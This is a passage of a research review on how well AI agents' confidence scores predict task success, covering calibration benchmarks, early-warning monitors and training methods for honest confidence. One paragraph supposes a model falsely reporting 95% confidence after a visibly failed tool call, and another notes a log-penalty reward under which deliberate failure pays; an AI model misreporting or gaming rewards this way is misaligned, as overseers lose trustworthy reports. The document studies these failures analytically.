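With a = 1 and b = −1.6, for example, an estimate of 73% becomes 35%. As long as a is positive, the order of the runs stays the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.58. When a score is so weakly related to success, the corrected estimates will mostly be close to the overall success rate. They are then well calibrated for the same reason as a constant score, and nearly as useless for choosing which patches to check.

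The prompt may have added real information for Gemini and Claude. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed runs and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These differences could be due to chance, so a larger sample would have to confirm them before a developer could count on getting better rankings for the extra cost.

### Newer agents are not consistently better

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, had later models rate their own work from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their work an average of 20 points above the official scores on hidden tests, and their ratings had little correlation with those scores.

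GPT-5.6 Sol also rated its work too high, giving ratings in the mid-90s to several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its work too low, for example giving 86% to two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On one very hard task, rebuilding the programming language PHP, both models identified their runs as poor but still rated them around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. These ratings estimate the quality of the work, not the chance of complete success, so they aren't directly comparable with Kaddour and colleagues' figures. Still, they suggest that a correction fitted to one model could make another model's ratings less accurate.

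In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents working on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average, but by less when they had more information. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) covers agents that act through a physical or simulated body. Eight models judged how their own runs were going and stated their confidence in each judgment. That confidence separated right judgments from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of judgment.

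### Why deep-research agents do much better

*Last Step Matters* reports a mean AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that deep-research agents state at their last step. These agents search the web for answers to difficult questions. Their average confidence was still far too high. In the longer runs it was 65% at the end, when only about 31% of the runs succeeded. That gap is about as large as those Kaddour and colleagues found for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude, so the big difference is in ranking. The two experiments differ in several ways:

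| | Kaddour and colleagues, after the run | *Last Step Matters*, last step |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Change a software project | Find a short answer |
| Source of the estimate | A second agent with the same model | The agent itself |
| Evidence | The task, the code and the patch | The whole run, including search results |
| Models | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Two Qwen3.5 models, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 |
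| AUROC | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.74 to 0.92 |

Short answers may be easier to check than patches. One question describes a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. An agent that finds a biography matching every clue has good evidence for its answer. A patch can look just as convincing even when nothing in the code shows that it will pass the tests.

Failure may also be easier to see in a search, because an agent that never finds a match has a long list of unsuccessful queries in its transcript. The main prompt in *Last Step Matters* includes an instruction to lower confidence if similar searches have already failed. By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues' second agent saw only the finished patch after the run, so it could not tell whether the first agent had struggled.

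Neither explanation has been tested directly, and one result suggests that the type of task is not the only factor. *Last Step Matters* also ran three of its models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. At the end of those runs, the AUROC was 0.79 for GLM-4.7, 0.85 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.87 for the larger one. These agents could see the output of their commands, whereas the second agent in Kaddour and colleagues' study could not run anything. Access to such evidence may matter more than whether the task is coding or searching, but no experiment has varied it while keeping the models and tasks the same.

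The wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the high AUROC, though the evidence is thin. In the main prompt, the researchers asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not whether the run would succeed. Two other prompts about the final answer also gave much better rankings at the end of the run than in the middle, but the researchers tried them on only one model.

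The aggregation rule explains part of the contrast with Oh and colleagues, who averaged stated confidence over all turns. In the deep-research runs, the same kind of average had a mean AUROC of only 0.71, and the lowest confidence at any step had a mean AUROC of 0.69. An average mixes the agent's confidence at the last step, when it has seen all the evidence it will get, with guesses made before it had found anything.

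Final confidence also compared well with agreement across repeated runs. *Last Step Matters* tested ten agreement scores on two models, using eight runs per task. Final confidence from one run beat all ten on the two web-search benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, semantic entropy did better, with AUROCs of 0.783 and 0.822, compared with 0.763 and 0.744 for final confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan had found that agreement did slightly better than self-assessment, so the better choice seems to depend on the task.

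### Failures without doubt

An agent can fail without being uncertain. Suppose a customer asks to cancel "the second flight", meaning the second leg of the outward journey, and the agent cancels the return flight. If the model strongly favours that reading, its tool call has a high probability. When it reviews the transcript, it reads the request the same way and judges the run a success, and extra runs cancel the same flight. Bouchard and Chauhan's results show how common repeated failure can be, whatever its cause. In 502 of 1,390 combinations of model and τ²-bench task, all four runs failed, and the judge found that 40% of the extra runs had reached the same outcome as the original.

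An agent can also fail because of errors it can't see. For example, a booking tool may return a confirmation even though the airline's system never saved the reservation, and the agent then fails even if it followed every instruction correctly. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not suit environments where tools or users give unreliable or deliberately misleading information. They suggest modelling separately how far each source can be trusted. That requires evidence about the source, which the agent's confidence in its own actions can't provide.

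A model can also misreport, since its stated confidence is text it writes and need not match the evidence in the transcript. If training has rewarded reports of success, a model may write "95%" after a tool call has visibly failed. The token probabilities of that report can also be high, and extra runs may end with the same false message. Someone has to check the reservation in the airline's database to catch the false report.

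## How early can a score warn that a run is failing?

An operator can use a confidence score from the end of a run to decide whether to discard the result, but by then the agent may already have spent money or sent emails. For the harness to intervene sooner, the score must work on an unfinished run. For web research, *Last Step Matters* found that none of the usual scores gives much warning until the run is almost over.

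### Halfway through a search

These were the deep-research runs from the previous section. The five models had 27 billion to one trillion parameters, and each run allowed up to 80 tool calls. The tasks were 200 questions from BrowseComp (which asks for facts that are hard to find online), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam. Every model attempted every question eight times. Runs averaged 32 steps on BrowseComp and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam.

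At each step the researchers recorded the agent's stated confidence and four scores based on its token probabilities. For runs of at least 11 steps, they then measured how well each score predicted the final result when the run was cut off at each tenth of its length. Halfway through, no score had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were below 0.70, compared with 0.85 for stated confidence at the end. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the midpoint figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

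A detector that flags every run with a stated confidence below 0.9 would raise far more false alarms halfway through a run than at the end. Halfway through, it would catch 96% of the runs that later failed, but only 64% of its flags would be right, compared with 62% if it flagged every run. At the end, it would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of its flags would be right. Live monitoring is harder still because nobody knows where the halfway point is until the run has ended.

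A low AUROC at the midpoint doesn't prove that a score is bad, because the outcome may still be undecided. Suppose half the runs have a 60% chance of success at that point, the other half have a 40% chance, and a perfect score equals each run's chance. If one run that later succeeds and one that later fails are drawn at random, the score ranks them correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties them with probability 0.48. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, and no other score could do better with the same information.

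### Path switching

*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early scores to path switching, in which an agent drops its current line of search and tries another. One run was about the headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador:

| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Repeat the search in other words | 65% |
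| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch to a search that combines both clues | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The answer was correct. A detector that stopped runs rated below 60% would have ended this one at step 4, just before the agent found the right page. The early ratings were for searches that the agent soon abandoned, so they were weak evidence about the final answer.

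To count switches, the researchers searched the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". A check against human labels showed that nearly all the detected switches were real, but the search missed about a quarter of all switches. Even so, it found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 37% and 1.3.

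If switching is the cause, confidence should become more informative once the agent has made its last switch. The researchers tested this on GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, grouping the questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded:

| Successful attempts | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

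Confidence improved in every group, so question difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. However, five steps after the last switch, the agent is also closer to the end of the run and has collected more evidence, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the last switch from the effect of this later position. A live monitor also can't make much use of the result, because nobody knows at the time whether a switch will be the last.

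### Stepping in or starting again

*Last Step Matters* also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In the method from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the agent stops to reflect and make a new plan when its stated confidence falls below 0.8 during the run. In BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes the run first. If its final confidence is below 0.9, it starts again from scratch, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong.

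The researchers tested both on two models and all three question sets, and counted every step, including reflection and retries. For a similar number of steps, retrying gave higher accuracy in all six cases, and each additional retry raised it further.

The two methods differ in more than timing. A retry gives the agent a fresh start and a hint about which answer to avoid, and either could help even if the confidence score were poor. Retrying also suits web research because searches don't have to be undone, whereas an agent that has booked the wrong flight must cancel it before trying again.

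### Why good step scores don't add up to a good run score

A developer might instead have the agent rate each step and multiply the ratings. Suppose a run has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the run. The chance of success then depends on how the failures are spread over the runs:

| How step failures occur | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.95²⁰ = 36% |
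| All together, in the same 5% of runs | 95% |
| Never together, with one in every run | 0% |

A score of 0.95 for every step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. For two steps, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two steps, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 90.25% when ρ is 0 and 95% when ρ is 1.

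Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Its built-in planner can calculate how far the agent is from its goal, so they counted a step as correct if it did not increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the steps predicted that 49% of runs would complete 20 steps without a mistake, but 62% did, because mistakes tended to occur in the same runs.

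Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the agent rates each of the 20 steps at 99% when the true rate is 95%, the product is 0.82. Lin and colleagues saw errors grow this way on chains of four unrelated questions, where the ECE was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. The product also doesn't account for recovery. An agent that mistypes a command, reads the error message and corrects it may still complete the task despite the failed step.

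### Calibration at checkpoints

The alternative is to have the agent estimate the success of the whole run at several checkpoints and compare each estimate with the final result. Lin and colleagues call the resulting ECE the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. They also found that a single figure for all checkpoints can hide large errors, because early underconfidence can cancel late overconfidence. The table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate among the runs that got that far:

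| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the agents could take at most six steps. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, a standard correction fitted to all the checkpoints together reduced the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence.

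Part of the drift occurs because successful runs in ALFWorld usually finish early, so most runs still going near the 50-step limit will fail. To stay calibrated, an agent has to lower its estimate of success as the steps pass, and these agents didn't lower theirs enough.

Lin and colleagues then compared stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. On ALFWorld, the step count performed clearly better. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for stated confidence. On HotpotQA, stated confidence performed better for Gemini, and the two were too close to tell apart for Qwen.

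The step count has an advantage in this comparison because the AUROC mixes checkpoints from all stages, so ranking step 45 of one run as more likely to fail than step 5 of another can raise its score. If an operator compares ten runs that are all at step 20, the step count is the same for each, so its AUROC is 0.5. Mixing stages could also explain Llama's AUROC of 0.293. Its confidence may rise over time while the remaining runs become more likely to fail, which would lower the AUROC even if Llama ranks runs at the same step reasonably well.

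The choice of measure matters for calibration too. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, ICML 2026) showed that a series of confidence scores can do well on standard measures and still be badly wrong at individual steps. In an invented example, half of all runs succeed, nothing that happens during a run changes the odds, and the agent always states 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second. The average is 0.5, which matches the success rate, so a Brier score computed from the average is 0.25, the same as for an agent that correctly states 0.5 both times. But a harness that interrupts runs when the score falls below 0.3 would interrupt every run at the second step.

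Their remedy is to apply a rule such as the Brier score at each step and average the results. In the example, this gives 0.41 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines the target the same way, as the probability of success given everything that has happened so far. When Raghu and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence on τ²-bench, the AUROC changed by only 0.3 standard errors, while their step-by-step score changed by 43 standard errors. They also warn against excluding runs that hit a step limit. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, excluding them would have removed 47% of the sample, and those runs were about three times as long as the rest.

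### Adding behaviour to token probabilities

Several methods try to improve on simple averages by modelling how uncertainty passes from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues describe two early ones, SAUP and UProp. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) adds up the uncertainty of the steps, giving more weight to steps judged critical. According to Mao's *Thesis Proposal* (2026), it does this with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from visible signals. UProp separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions. It estimates this by sampling other paths the agent could have taken, which requires extra model calls. Weighting turns does not always improve the score, since Bouchard and Chauhan's version did worse than simple rules.

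Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the observation that an agent can be confident while it is stuck. Their method computes four numbers:

- the average negative logprob of the important words in a message, leaving out numbers, function words and very predictable tokens
- how closely the agent's message repeats one of its recent messages, in meaning and in wording
- how little a tool's result has to do with the tool call
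- how little the customer's reply has to do with the agent's message

The risk of a step is the largest of the four, after weighting. If an agent asks a customer to restart the phone for the third time, for example, the token probabilities may be high, but the repetition score alone makes the step risky. The score for the run combines the riskiest step with the average of the riskiest few:

run score = (1 − w) × average of the highest step risks + w × highest step risk

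On τ²-bench, TRACER had the best AUROC in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of customer service, with values from 0.673 to 0.809 and an average of 0.73. Token entropy averaged 0.57. But the comparison did not include run length, and the highest risk in a long run tends to exceed the highest in a short one. Some of TRACER's success may therefore come from detecting long runs, which are more likely to fail on this benchmark.

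The early-warning results are harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER flagged 97.4% of the failed telecom runs within the first fifth of their length. But Tayebati and colleagues counted only failed runs, so a detector that flagged every run at the first step would score 100%. They don't report how often TRACER flagged successful runs that early.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, connect related steps in a graph. In their method, RUPA, links have different strengths. A link to an earlier error message has a strength of 0.85, for example, while a link to the previous step has only 0.35. The current step takes on a weighted average of the uncertainty of the steps it is linked to. If the error message has an uncertainty of 0.9 and the previous step 0.2, the inherited uncertainty is

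(0.85 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.2) / (0.85 + 0.35) = 0.70

This leaves out adjustments for how old a step is and how reliable each kind of link is. RUPA then adds the uncertainty of the current step's own tokens.

Ma and colleagues tested six open models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These are the average AUROCs for complete runs:

| Method | What it adds to token probabilities | AUROC |
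|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Nothing | 0.64 |
| UProp | Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions | 0.66 |
| SAUP | More weight on critical steps | 0.67 |
| TRACER | Repetition and mismatched replies | 0.67 |
| RUPA | Links to related steps and errors | 0.71 |

RUPA had the highest average for every model, but most of the margins are small, and Ma and colleagues had to rebuild SAUP and UProp from their descriptions. TRACER's lead over entropy on τ²-bench was only 0.02 in these tests, compared with 0.16 in its developers' tests. The models were different, so this is not an exact replication, but the original advantage doesn't hold for every model.

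Ma and colleagues report that RUPA also did better than the other methods on unfinished runs, though they tested this with only one model. They have stronger evidence that RUPA is useful during a run. They had agents propose several actions at each step and carried out the one with the lowest uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-27B solved 21.3% of the tasks with RUPA, 14.1% with token entropy and 10.5% with random choice. A score can evidently help choose the next action even when it can't yet predict the run's result.

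A second model can also check a run for signs of failure. In a small experiment in *Last Step Matters*, GLM-5.1 checked GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's stated confidence, so the transcripts contained some early evidence of failure that the agent's confidence did not reflect. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for GLM-5.1.

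### Predicting the next command

Predicting whether the next command will work is an easier problem. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) does this without the agent's token probabilities. Its method, Speculative Uncertainty, adapts a technique for speeding up language models in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. Here the draft model, which has 4 billion parameters, reads what the agent has already written and assigns a probability to each token. This takes about a tenth of a second per step.

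A simple classifier then uses the last three steps to predict whether the command will run without an error. When a command went on to fail, the draft model had been more uncertain than usual about the reasoning but less uncertain about the command itself. The classifier therefore treats the two separately, because averaging them would lose much of the signal.

Grotov and Malykh trained the draft model and the classifier on 10,000 runs of Qwen3-Coder-480B. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, their method had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.82 for a classifier with access to the agent's own token probabilities. A draft model that wasn't trained on agent runs had an AUROC of 0.61. The method also worked for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an AUROC of 0.76 after training on Claude's runs and 0.69 after training on Qwen's.

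They then used the score to block risky commands and have the agent try something else. DA-Code is a set of data-analysis tasks:

| | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that failed | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Change in tokens per task | −14% | −19% |
| Tasks solved | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |

The agent made fewer errors and cost less, but it did not solve more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the gate blocked 72% of the commands that would have failed and 14% of those that would have worked, which is about 15 bad commands and 11 good ones out of every 100. A failed command can also be useful, such as a test run to reproduce a bug. The results come from a single evaluation, so the drop in tasks solved from 49% to 44% could be due to chance, but they give no reason to treat a failed command as a sign of a failed run.

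### When an early warning should be possible

A score can predict failure early only if something in the run so far has already made failure likely. This should be more common in tasks where the agent rarely changes course. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.0, the agent's actions change files, so earlier steps limit what it can do later. *Last Step Matters* detected switches in 50% of these runs, compared with 87% on BrowseComp, and stated confidence was more informative at the midpoint:

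| Model | Web research, 50% of the run | TerminalBench, 50% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.781 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.717 |

Lasting changes are not enough by themselves, since Kaddour and colleagues found mid-run doubt nearly uninformative on larger coding tasks.

Loops should also be detectable early. If an agent sends the same request to the same tool and gets the same error, another attempt will probably fail too. Software can find the repetition by comparing the texts, even if the model gives each new attempt a high probability. Some repetition is harmless, such as checking several customers' orders in turn, so the detector has to check whether anything has changed between attempts.

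In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that the first wrong step came about 35% of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. Only 10% of Qwen's runs with a wrong step succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. Qwen's overall figures imply that about 78% of its runs without one succeeded. In roughly six out of ten cases the agent got back to where it had been, so Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps lost on the way. Harder tasks may also cause both the mistakes and the failures. Either way, a monitor that recognised the first wrong step could have given a strong warning with most of the run still to go. The agents' own confidence would not have given that warning, because it averaged about 85% at that step.

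A warning about an irreversible action must come before the agent takes it. Once an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, a monitor can easily predict failure, but the warning comes too late to prevent it. The harness can hold a delete command before running it and check whether the user asked for that file to be deleted. This check doesn't require predicting how the rest of the run will go.

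## Can training make the stated number trustworthy?

Developers usually train a reasoning model on questions with checkable answers, giving it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On a question where it has a 20% chance of guessing right, the model gets an average reward of 0.2 for guessing and 0 for saying it doesn't know, so training favours guessing. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so this training doesn't discourage it from stating 95% every time.

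### A reward for honest odds

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the reward. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives

reward = Y − (q − Y)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence costs 0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

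p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest on average by reporting the true probability. Its average score is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of success, reporting 60% scores 0.36 on average and reporting 90% scores 0.27.

A scoring rule is called proper if an honest forecast does best under it, but not every proper rule works here. If the logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0, while an honest attempt with an even chance of success would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. Deliberate failure would get a higher reward until the chance of success reached about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that bounded penalties avoid this problem if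 correctness has enough weight in the reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, having removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets, which ranged from trivia to maths:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
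| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the stated confidence could not rank answers at all. RLCR improved ranking and calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and without the second large model that the classifier needs. On unfamiliar questions, though, its ECE of 0.21 is still high. A version trained on maths problems did worse outside maths, with an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60.

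Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding that analysis before the stated number reduced the ordinarily trained model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

A second team, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), got similar results in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They rewarded a right answer with 2q − q² and a wrong one with −q², which is the same formula in another form. On five sets of factual questions, their training reduced the ECE from 0.357 to 0.036. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Temperature scaling of the original model's confidence left that share at 69.4%.

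### Why training can leave the numbers too high

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes, so it can't reward a confidence score that the model never states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores that three models stated before any such training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and they gave wrong answers the same few high scores as right ones.

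Wang and colleagues prove that training then corrects the model only slowly. If the model states the value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the push on that value's logit is

πᵢ · (average reward for stating cᵢ − average reward overall)

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.3 is about 0.0036. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong.

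Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered the ECE, but the model's stated confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The evidence on ranking is mixed. The AUROC did not rise during training, yet the trained model averaged 0.82 on eight maths benchmarks, compared with 0.72 for the original.

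Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the stated confidence in each one with a target:

target = ½ × share of the 50 that are right + ½ × Y

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target confidence is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1, the training set includes equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

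Using CalibSFT before reinforcement learning improved the average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With RLCR, the ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Ranking on other subjects improved much less, from an AUROC of 0.694 to 0.713. CalibSFT alone made ranking on those subjects worse than in the original model.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

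*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate its chance of success when it first reads a question and again when it has an answer, with a different target for each estimate. If six of eight attempts at a question succeed, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight. After reasoning, the target is 1 for the six right answers and 0 for the two wrong ones.

The training algorithm compares attempts at the same question, which all have the same target for the first estimate. If the model also states nearly the same number every time, the attempts earn nearly the same reward and the model learns little from them. Finlay and colleagues therefore start by training the first estimate alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

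They trained both models on maths problems and compared CALIBER with their own version of RLCR and with a version of CALIBER in which they swapped the two targets. These are the ECEs of the estimate made after reasoning:

| Test set | RLCR, 7B | Swapped, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | RLCR, 30B | Swapped, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
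| GPQA | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.529 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

The matched targets helped most on unfamiliar subjects, although calibration on SimpleQA remained poor. The maths figures are probably slightly optimistic for every method, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose the best version of each model and to report its results. Ranking improved less consistently than calibration. On maths, CALIBER's AUROC was better than RLCR's for the smaller model (0.806 against 0.753) but slightly worse for the larger one (0.797 against 0.807). Confidence also changed only modestly. Outside maths, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

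Guo and colleagues tried a signal in the middle of the reasoning. They trained a model to write a special marker whenever it was unsure of a fact, so that software could look the fact up before the model settled on an answer. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earns 0 with the marker and −2 without. Using the marker therefore pays when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p), or p < 4/7

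That is a threshold of about 57%, which depends on the penalties, as Chow's did. After training, the marker appeared in 58.7% of responses with wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain probably came from more responses ending with a proper answer line (99.9%, up from 58.9%).

The simpler signal, confidence stated at the end, worked slightly better for deciding when to search. When each model could look up evidence once per question, the model trained to state its confidence searched on 48% of the questions and answered 41.6% correctly, while the model trained to use the marker searched on 61% and answered 40.9% correctly. Both experiments used factual questions, and Guo and colleagues expect that agents may need several markers for different kinds of failure.

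### A better estimate inside the model

Another approach starts from the model's activations. The small classifier with which Xi and colleagues read them in Qwen3-14B is a linear probe, applied at the last token before the final answer:

probe score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with known answers, then used it unchanged on three other sets. These are the ECEs for Qwen3-14B:

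| Test set | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across these sets and a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than the stated number's. Its AUROC was also higher, for example 0.913 versus 0.812 on EntityQuestions.

The probe was much worse at choosing among several answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues compared right answers only with wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than picking the most common answer.

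An invented example shows how both results can be true. A model attempts an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then attempts a hard one ten times and gets it right once. A score of 0.9 for every easy attempt and 0.1 for every hard one is perfectly calibrated. If each right attempt is paired with each wrong one, the right attempt has the higher score in 81 of the 100 pairs, the same score in 18 and the lower score in one, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within each question every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

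Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects whether the subject of a question is familiar to the model. This familiarity is probably similar in every attempt, even when one attempt gives the right name and another gives the wrong one.

### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

Customers of a commercial model can't read its activations, so Xi and colleagues used the probe only to prepare training examples. They sampled 20 reasoning traces per question, replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score, and had another model reject traces whose wording no longer fitted the number. In one trace, the model had named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence, but the correct answer was Glasgow. The edited trace kept York but lowered the confidence to 66%.

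They then trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 traces in which the stated numbers had been replaced. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE of the stated number fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA. On the other three datasets, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and the AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Giving all traces for a question the same average score reduced this average ECE further, to 0.099. The same training without the replaced numbers left it at 0.522.

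A correction fitted to TriviaQA after the fact transferred much less well. It lowered the ECE to 0.013 on TriviaQA but only to 0.274 on the other sets.

The probe's scores also made better training targets than the model's actual success rate on each question, even though the success rate was the more accurate label. Training on the success rates gave an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's ranking of the questions is easier to learn because it reflects information the model already has. To test this, they trained the model on targets that combined the probe's ranking with the values of the success rates, and the ECE was 0.145. Targets that combined the success rates' ranking with the probe's values gave an ECE of 0.233.

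The retrained model inherits the probe's weaknesses. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67. On maths problems, the probe could still rank answers, but its scores were no longer calibrated. The evidence comes from short-answer questions and two models with at most 14 billion parameters.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found in *EPICAR* that better ranking can come with worse calibration. They trained models on the models' own correct solutions to maths problems, and also to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution was correct. Their score is a form of P(True). Ranking and calibration both improved for Qwen3-8B. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, ranking improved (AUROC rose from 0.408 to 0.637) but calibration worsened (ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.297).

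### Learning to score whole runs

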